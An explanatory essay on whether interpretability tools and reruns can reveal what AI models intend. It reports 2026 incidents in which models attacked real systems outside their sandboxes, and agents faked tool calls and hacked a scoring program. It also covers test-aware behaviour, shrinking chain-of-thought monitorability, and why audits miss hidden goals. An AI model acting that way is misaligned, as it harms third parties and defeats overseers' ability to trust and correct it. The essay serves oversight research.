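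The study is good evidence that recognizing the tests improved the model's score, but what the model intended is much less clear. Nanda and colleagues write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers thought recognizing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they didn't conclude that it was scheming. They also noted that the model did no worse than its predecessor even under the worst steering.

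Both explanations predict what the researchers saw. If a model behaves well to pass a test, it has less reason to behave well once it stops suspecting one. If suspicion only reminds it of its principles, removing the suspicion makes it more likely to overlook them. A better experiment would create a situation in which the two explanations predict different behavior. For example, researchers could lead the model to believe it was in a test that rewarded the unethical action. A model that wanted to pass would then take that action, whereas one that had been reminded of its principles should refuse.

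According to Nanda and colleagues, a direction made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well here as directions from sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool.

### What the internals added after real incidents

The question of intention arises most directly when a model has already done harm. In the worst of the four security incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install packages. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic at first more or less accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

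The researchers read the model's reasoning, asked the model questions at various points in the transcript, and reran it from those points with altered evidence. They also examined its activations, using a natural language autoencoder to put them into sentences and the T-lens to measure how closely each one resembles the activations that usually come before a given word.

The T-lens gave a small hint of unspoken doubt. In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words there. But this kind of doubt could be about anything, and a difference of 3.4 percentage points is weak evidence for a claim about belief.

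The sentences from the autoencoder were more specific. The model referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these the tool's description indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description indicated that a real one had loaded. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was simulated, since the tool might have repeated that text.

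Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was rationalizing, or looking for reasons to do what it was going to do anyway. For 103 of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the tool consistently produced descriptions of rationalizing, such as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers acknowledged that the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

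The researchers applied a similar test to an internal research model that had broken into another organization's systems. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. Ten of these answers gave a consistent sign of rationalization. The researchers found no reliable sign when the model admitted that a target was real and stopped. The innocent explanation predicts the same difference, since a model that is stopping has no reason to argue for continuing, so this comparison cannot rule that explanation out.

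Anthropic called the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic's researchers said they trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because they had the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable when interpretability tools are so new, but it is also awkward, because the researchers were trying to find out, among other things, whether the model's own account was honest.

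### What running the model again showed

The stronger evidence about Mythos 5 came from its behavior under altered conditions. The researchers first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the signs in isolation, but once it was committed to the task, it either didn't recognize them or didn't say so openly.

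The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to settle on its plan, with and without added signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. By the use principle, the model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't seem to have made the attack acceptable to it, since weakening that belief barely changed what it did.

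That explanation must be incomplete, because certainty changed the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A model that intended to attack real systems would not have been deterred so easily. The evidence fits better with a model that wanted to finish its task and ignored any doubt it could explain away.

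Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a separate incident, is a clearer case. In its reasoning, the model explicitly described the company's website as real. When researchers reran the scenario without changes, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Further proof that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was about 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading. A direct instruction that access was prohibited cut it to zero. The researchers therefore established, without examining activations, that what mattered was the model's belief that it had permission.

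| What the researchers varied | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5: signs that the internet was real | Admitted the possibility far more often, but acted much the same |
| Mythos 5: a flat statement that the host was real | Stopped uploading by the original route |
| Opus 4.7: proof that the company was real | Acted much the same |
| Opus 4.7: a notice that access was not permitted | Mostly stopped |

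Mythos 5's behavior also makes it hard to attribute any settled belief or intention to it. Its answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in response to ordinary questions, but 27% of the time when the researchers said that the answer would be a private note. When an answer acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why the model was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time. A reminder of the task's limits made it stop in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since.

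This kind of instability gives the objection to propositional interpretability its force. A log might record "this is real" at one step and "this is simulated" at the next, and both entries might be accurate. Anthropic wrote that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They settled on describing how the model reasoned and acted, calling it biased and reckless, and found no evidence that it had goals beyond the task.

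A separate incident showed the same gap between the model's statements and its actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results with models from other companies.

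### An investigation that had only transcripts

The outside investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 incident had much less to work with. In that incident, about 700 AI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and the contents of the message board.

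They couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched their report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

The transcripts still plainly showed much of what the agents were trying to do, without the need for a probe. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

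These conclusions depend on the records, and some agents had tampered with them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators saw only obvious, small-scale tests of the technique but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, and in the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about tampering wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. That makes the written reasoning more believable, though the evidence for this also comes from written reasoning.

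The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. The investigators found no case of the agents lying about the evidence but weren't confident they would have noticed.

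Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it. He is right that activations would have provided evidence beyond what the agents themselves wrote. But Anthropic's results give little reason to think that reading the activations would have settled what the agents intended. Its researchers learned more by rerunning the models under altered conditions, which requires access to a model but not to its internals.

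The investigators at OpenAI couldn't do that either. Their agreement with the company also left out the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is close to asking what the agents were prepared to do for their goal. The investigators couldn't answer that from a transcript, because it covers only the circumstances that arose. If they had been able to run the research model on the saved transcripts, they could have recomputed its activations and changed the evidence it was given to see what it would do.

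## Whether an explanation of a model's thoughts can be trusted

Recomputing the research model's activations would have given the investigators at OpenAI long lists of numbers that someone still had to put into words. Christiano's explainer C, from 2016, was meant to do this. Training it was a problem because a developer can't reward true explanations without knowing which ones are true. By 2026 several group​s had built such explainers, using different methods to train them without that knowledge.

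### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network takes the vault camera's view and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system then searches for plans whose predicted videos people would like. Some of these plans keep thieves out, but others produce equally good videos while letting a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

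To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope it will also answer truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

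This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault keeps the thief out | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
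| Training: the thief carries the diamond off in plain view | No | "No" | "No" |
| Training: the thief clumsily tampers with the camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: the thief tampers in a way no viewer could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters agree on every training example, so more examples of the same kind can't separate them. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, training favors the simulator because it copies the mistake.

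The CoinRun researchers had a similar problem and solved it by moving the coin. Here the developers would need scenes in which people are fooled but the developers know the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100, answers correctly throughout training and still misses tampering that no person would have thought of.

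Full access to the weights doesn't remove the difficulty, because the reporter already has the predictor's internal results, and the developers still have no answer key to check its reports against. The predictor may have units for whatever occupies each point in space but none for "the diamond". An honest reporter would have to combine these units correctly, but many other combinations would also match people's answers on simple scenes. Reverse-engineering the reporter might show whether it imitates a viewer, if researchers could recognize the machinery that does this.

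Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown that training would avoid producing the simulator. They reject any method for which they can imagine one plausible failure, which is a very strict standard. But they chose an easy question, whether a diamond is in a room. The answer is a plain fact about the world, and a reporter that can't be trusted on it is unlikely to do better on a model's goals.

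### Turning an activation into words and back

A natural language autoencoder scores explanations without an answer key, by testing whether a second network can use them to recover the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair of networks as follows.

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one position in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
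2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt. It writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the same layer, reads only those passages and produces an activation of its own.
4. Training compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a small error.

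If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation),

so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the mean.

A high score doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and lists what a language model would probably be thinking about at that point. This stage gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the training on reconstruction raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

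The first stage is rather like training a human simulator, with Opus 4.5 in place of the human, because Opus is given only the text, not the activation. The second stage is the main advance, because it can improve the explanations without anyone already knowing the right answer. If the activation contains something a reader wouldn't expect from the text, the explanation they would expect will reconstruct the activation badly, and the verbalizer can do better by mentioning what is missing.

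But the verbalizer gains only as much from reporting the missing fact as that fact contributes to the activation. Suppose that tampering is the most important fact about the vault but accounts for only 1% of the variation in the vault predictor's activations. An explanation that leaves it out loses at most 0.01, so a score of 0.80 would fall no lower than 0.79.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude

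Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing case because the explanations led to evidence that anyone could check.

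In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

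The method also detected Claude's unspoken suspicions that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They read explanations at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test. If one explanation in 1,000 did so by mistake, this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts, or about 18% with 200 positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare one condition with another. As they expected, the figure rose when they steered Claude toward suspecting a test, fell when they steered it the other way, and fell or stayed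 the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

They then returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. In the original game, every team that had the model's weights also had its training data. The new test comes close to giving an auditor, here an AI agent, the weights without the data. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. With the new tool and no training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

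That is a clear improvement, but the rate is still low. Ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, but an overseer would have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones. The researchers also read a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for errors in reward models, and an overseer might not have that help. When they read a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

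The verbalizer, too, began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the reward models' errors. It may have drawn some of this knowledge from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor may not mind where a true clue comes from, but this possibility weakens the evidence that the tool can read what a model is thinking at a given moment.

### Whether good reconstruction makes an explanation true

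The explanations often contain false statements. When Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighboring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although reconstruction improved greatly.

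The researchers looked for signs that the two networks had developed a private code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. They also found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify which claims in a given explanation were true.

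For a stronger check, the researchers edited the explanations and used the edits to steer Claude. In the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, Claude had to give an odd number but learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude with that edit, it gave odd numbers more often.

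Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such experiments find a state that influences the model's choice, but deny that the experiments show what the state is. It might be a belief about the reward, a representation of an instruction, or a leaning toward certain answers, and steering would affect all of these in the same way. Likewise, they argue, an apparent suspicion of being tested might be a state that only registers artificial wording, since either would weaken if the prompts were more realistic. On their view, reconstruction requires an explanation to identify an activation, which it could do without describing the activation correctly.

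Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one publicly released pair of networks. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each explanation, and the explanation was scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the real one. True explanations scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when a true explanation was compared with a copy in which a single claim had been made false, the true one scored higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

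Rewording the explanations made little difference here either, so the networks don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the phrasing. However, a paraphrase keeps false statements as well as true ones. If the two networks had come to use the name of one Korean king to mean Korean history in general, a paraphrase would still name the king, and the reconstructor would still succeed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar case, in which reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false.

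Denamganaï's test was small and covered only claims about the text the model had read, which are easy to check against the text itself. Claims about what the model was planning are harder to test, because an experimenter would first have to know what it was planning, and there is no answer key for that.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that explanations can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. The researchers trained the networks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Early in training, the explanations improved on every measure. Later, they revealed less about how Qwen had solved math problems and when a passage was written, while reconstruction continued to improve. Adding a short final stage that used a judge to reward true claims and penalize false ones made the explanations more accurate. But the judge could only check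 claims against the text, so this stage has the same limits as training the vault's reporter on simple scenes.

Their best result is more encouraging. They asked Qwen to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true when it was asked for an author's age or the period of a book. Since the researchers knew the correct answers independently, this is good evidence that explanations can bring out some of the knowledge that Qwen's activations contain but that it can't report when asked.

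The method did less well on questions about what a model would have done otherwise. When Qwen answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, neither longer training nor an improved design made the explanations better at showing whether the hint caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several tools that read activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances, which would be a serious limit for an overseer worried about a hidden trigger.

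### Asking a question instead

A verbalizer determines what its explanation covers, but the models that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained in *Activation Oracles* take in activations together with a question in English and answer that question. The training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the model under study had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after a passage. Christiano and colleagues imagined training the vault's reporter in essentially the same way, and both approaches depend on the hope that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones.

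The oracle worked to some extent on models retrained in a way it wasn't trained on. The researchers tested it on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have inferred it from what a reader of the prompt would believe, and at least on this task it was translating something from the activations.

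It was also wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess incorrectly and usually answer even when they have little evidence, because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percentage points. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether Claude thinks a user is Russian may say yes because the question makes that seem likely. If a verbalizer mentions Russian without being prompted, that is stronger evidence that Claude was thinking about it.

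The verbalizer, however, may never mention the subject an overseer cares about. An auditor could use the verbalizer to find leads and then question an oracle about them. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seems, since both usually start as copies of the model under investigation and could share its blind spots.

Researchers can also apply an explainer to the difference between two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of a retrained one and puts the difference into words. This method recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. On the harder task of detecting that retraining had made a model broadly misaligned, it did better than a method that used only the model's outputs but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

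Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, has a different plan for getting correct answers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an oversight model on the results of a very large number of experiments on another model. Each experiment is a short program. For example, to investigate whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, a program gives it the same set of tasks twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it. Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

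The oversight model learns to predict such results and to work backward from them. If asked where a model underperforms, it would propose kinds of tasks likely to produce a gap of more than 1.5 points. A person could then run the program to check the proposal. Steinhardt points out that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program determines the answer.

This would deal with the human simulator, because a reporter that gave the answer people expect would be penalized whenever the experiment came out differently. But the data are right only about what the program measures. If the model that rates the answers is bad at rating skill, the recorded gap may not reflect a real difference in skill. Somebody also has to turn each question into a program. One of Steinhardt's own examples is "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to?", and a program can test this only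 after someone has decided what behavior would count as having such an objective. And nobody can run the experiment that matters for a model that changes its behavior only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The plan was at an early stage when Steinhardt published it in July 2026, so there are no results yet that address these doubts.

### Reading what the model writes

For several years, overseers had a much easier way to learn how a model reasoned. Models did better on hard problems when they wrote out their reasoning first, and they wrote it in ordinary language, so no one had to train a translator. A second model could also read far more of this reasoning than people could. If a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, that reasoning is part of the computation, and an overseer can read it directly instead of relying on a report. Claude's false account of how it added 36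 and 59 was different, because Claude gave it after reaching the answer.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while models need to write their reasoning down and include the parts an overseer cares about. Both conditions weakened in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Even a monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught less at most output lengths.

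Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay that examines the system card, quotes results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Astra controlled 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The essay adds that Claude models used to have much more of this control than OpenAI's models, and that Astra has caught up.

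Astra also needs less written reasoning. According to the same essay, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could do math that takes a person about 30 minutes. Based on Astra's general ability, the essay's author would have expected five to nine minutes. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

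OpenAI staff attribute the decline to greater intelligence, but critics have suggested that the model's design is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that processes information repeatedly inside the network and so leaves some of the reasoning unexpressed. OpenAI denies that this explains the change, but the essay argues that the decline is too large to result from capability alone. The cause matters because developers could reverse a design choice, whereas a decline that comes with intelligence will continue.

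The written reasoning still has value. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave a readable trace. The essay objects that written reasoning can help with a bad plan without revealing it, just as a conspirator's notebook might contain only train times. OpenAI also says that its most worrying results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

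OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought, and its system card lists monitoring activations among the alternatives under study. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based on 25 interviews with experts, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. For now, natural language autoencoders suit auditing and investigation much better than monitoring, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of explanation.

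Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighboring activations to reduce the number of explanations needed. With groups of 16, the same transcript would need 625 explanations instead of 10,000. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen was making up a result, because signs of the invention ran through the whole passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

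Written reasoning also gives researchers one of their few chances to check these tools against something the model has stated. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and in some transcripts it wrote that it suspected a test. The natural language autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than reading the transcripts did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions, but even the explanations for words right next to Claude's statement showed no sign of suspicion. If models write down less of what they suspect, researchers will have fewer chances to catch such mistakes.

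## Whether inspection can show that nothing dangerous is there

A tool that misses suspicions Claude has just written down can still be very useful for finding problems, since one true finding is enough to hold a model back. But before relying on a model that has passed inspection, an overseer needs to know that the search would have found a dangerous goal if there were one, which takes complete coverage or a proof.

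### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that developers train 1,000 models and 100 of them have a hidden goal. An audit detects the goal in 75% of those models and never raises a false alarm. The 25 models it misses pass along with the 900 harmless ones, so 925 pass in all. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to 25/925, or about 2.7%.

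The clean result has lowered the odds of a hidden goal from 1:9 to 1:36. A clean result from this audit always divides the odds by four, so the final figure depends on the overseer's starting estimate, and nothing in the audit shows which estimate is right. An overseer who thought that half of such models had hidden goals would still put the chance at 20% after a clean audit.

The 75% is hard to establish as well, because auditors can measure it only on planted goals. AI agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of their audits of the model trained to please reward models. If an audit finds 13% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to only 8.8%. The rate may also fall if developers use the audit's readings in training. Work since 2024 has found that models trained against a monitoring tool can learn to evade it while keeping the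 behavior it was meant to catch. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) notes this result in OpenAI's research on written reasoning.

Auditing the model again helps to the extent that the second audit can find what the first one missed. Suppose the second audit also finds 75% of hidden goals overall.

| Share of the 25 missed goals that the second audit finds | Models with a hidden goal that pass both | Chance that a model passing both has one |
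|---|---|---|
| 75% (the audits fail independently) | 6.25 on average | 0.7% |
| 20% (they share most blind spots) | 20 | 2.2% |
| None (they share every blind spot) | 25 | 2.7% |

In the last row, the second audit finds the same 75 goals as the first. An overseer who assumed the audits were independent would report a risk of 0.7% when it was actually 2.7%. Running the same tool ten times could produce ten clean reports without lowering the risk.

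Now suppose the overseer wants a single clean audit to lower the estimated chance of a hidden goal from 10% to no more than one in 10,000. The audit would have to be able to find about 99.9% of hidden goals. To be 95% confident that it can, auditors would need to find roughly 3,300 planted goals in a row.

### Nanda's argument about reliability

Much of the case for looking inside a model rests on the idea that a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computations. Amodei made a related argument in 2025, that developers learn a jailbreak exists only when someone finds it, but looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

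In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal essay prompted by Amodei's, Nanda (2025) says he used to believe this kind of argument. He now calls it an "isolated demand for rigor", because it applies a standard to behavioral methods that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and Nanda also points out that researchers have no ground truth to check their results against. Showing that a model contains no deceptive circuit is harder still, because nobody knows whether understanding even 99% of the model would be enough.

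Nanda therefore doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he adds that he doesn't expect anything else to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive.

Interpretability can still be useful despite this argument. Behavioral tests may fail because a model recognizes them, whereas a search through its features may fail because the dictionary lacks the relevant one. If these failures don't usually coincide, using both methods catches more than using either alone. Nanda calls this a de-correlated signal. It would put a combined audit somewhere between the first and last rows of the table, though exactly where is an empirical question. Even methods that look different can fail together, for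 example if researchers built both from the same mistaken idea of what deception looks like.

One reader of the essay thought Nanda was too generous to behavioral methods. The reader argued that researchers had tested them on models with little training to make their answers look good, while companies work much harder to make commercial chatbots seem friendly. A commercial chatbot's internals might therefore be much more faithful than its words. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to suggest behavioral methods that could work despite such training. One is to edit the model's chain of thought so that it appears to have already concluded that it isn't being tested. Another is to question many copies of the model separately, so that they can't coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies.

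The reader's point is a good reason to keep looking inside models, but it doesn't answer the objection that inspection can't prove a negative. Nanda's own hedge comes closer to answering it. He says he can't predict what a very large number of AI researchers might achieve, and that they could, for instance, inspect every feature in a dictionary. He also expects the first systems with transformative effects to be much easier to evaluate than superintelligent ones. He told 80,000 Hours that people who get the early stages right could be "pretty confident" that such a system isn't sabotaging them.

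### What a complete search would have to cover

No matter how many AI researchers took part, they could inspect only the features in the dictionary. The part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also hold real concepts. Its size is a poor guide to what it could contain, because a probe needs only one direction to read a fact, and even a small part can have room for many directions. For example, if a model's activations have 4,000 dimensions with the variation spread evenly among them, and the autoencoder fails to reconstruct 10% of the variation, the missing part has room for 400 directions.

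A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, so the overseer would not need to show that the remainder was harmless. Another commenter replied that explanations so far accounted for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model often predicted a different next word than the original, which suggests how much ability a company might lose by deploying such a copy.

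A further reply was that a reconstruction could preserve information that the features' names don't capture, because it reproduces the exact strength of each feature. For example, a feature called "uncertainty" might have a strength of 2.1 in tests and 2.3 elsewhere. Later layers could respond to the difference, but anyone reading the label would see the same word in both cases.

Backup components, which take over when a researcher switches another component off, can also hide a dangerous mechanism. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model conceal a mistake. If an auditor switches off only the first, the model still conceals the mistake, so the first seems to play no part. Switching off only the second gives the same result. The auditor has to switch off both at once to find the mechanism, and a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs. If three components back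 one another up, there are more than 166 million groups of three to try.

This is a serious problem for Elhage and colleagues' hope of showing that features for deception play no part in certain circuits, because a feature with no measurable effect today could still be a backup. Real models do spread work across neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an auditor who can recognize them by their content doesn't have to try every combination.

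The amount to search grows again when a model works as an agent. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* suggests that size may be the main difficulty with the largest models. A run of 100,000 tokens through a network with 60 layers produces six million lists of activations. If a detector wrongly fires on one list in 100,000, it raises 60 false alarms, and auditors have to investigate every alarm or risk ignoring a real one.

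A plan also doesn't have to be present in the model all at once. An agent could save an innocent-looking note at step 40, then find it at step 900 and act on it using what it had learned since. An auditor might explain each step correctly and still have to work out what the steps accomplish together, partly from files stored outside the network.

### Whether networks are already clean

Some of these obstacles would shrink if networks were easier to read in the first place. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, argues that they are, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That figure isn't directly comparable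 with his estimate that about 90% have one main job in Qwen3-32B, since the models, tools and standards all differ. (The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

Cammarata's explanation of the remaining mess matters more for an audit than the percentage. If superposition is the cause, an auditor who knows two of a neuron's meanings has no clue to the third. Cammarata thinks that a neuron's new meanings instead develop from its old ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The three look unrelated in a list, but an auditor who knows how the neuron developed can see the connection and guess where to look for more.

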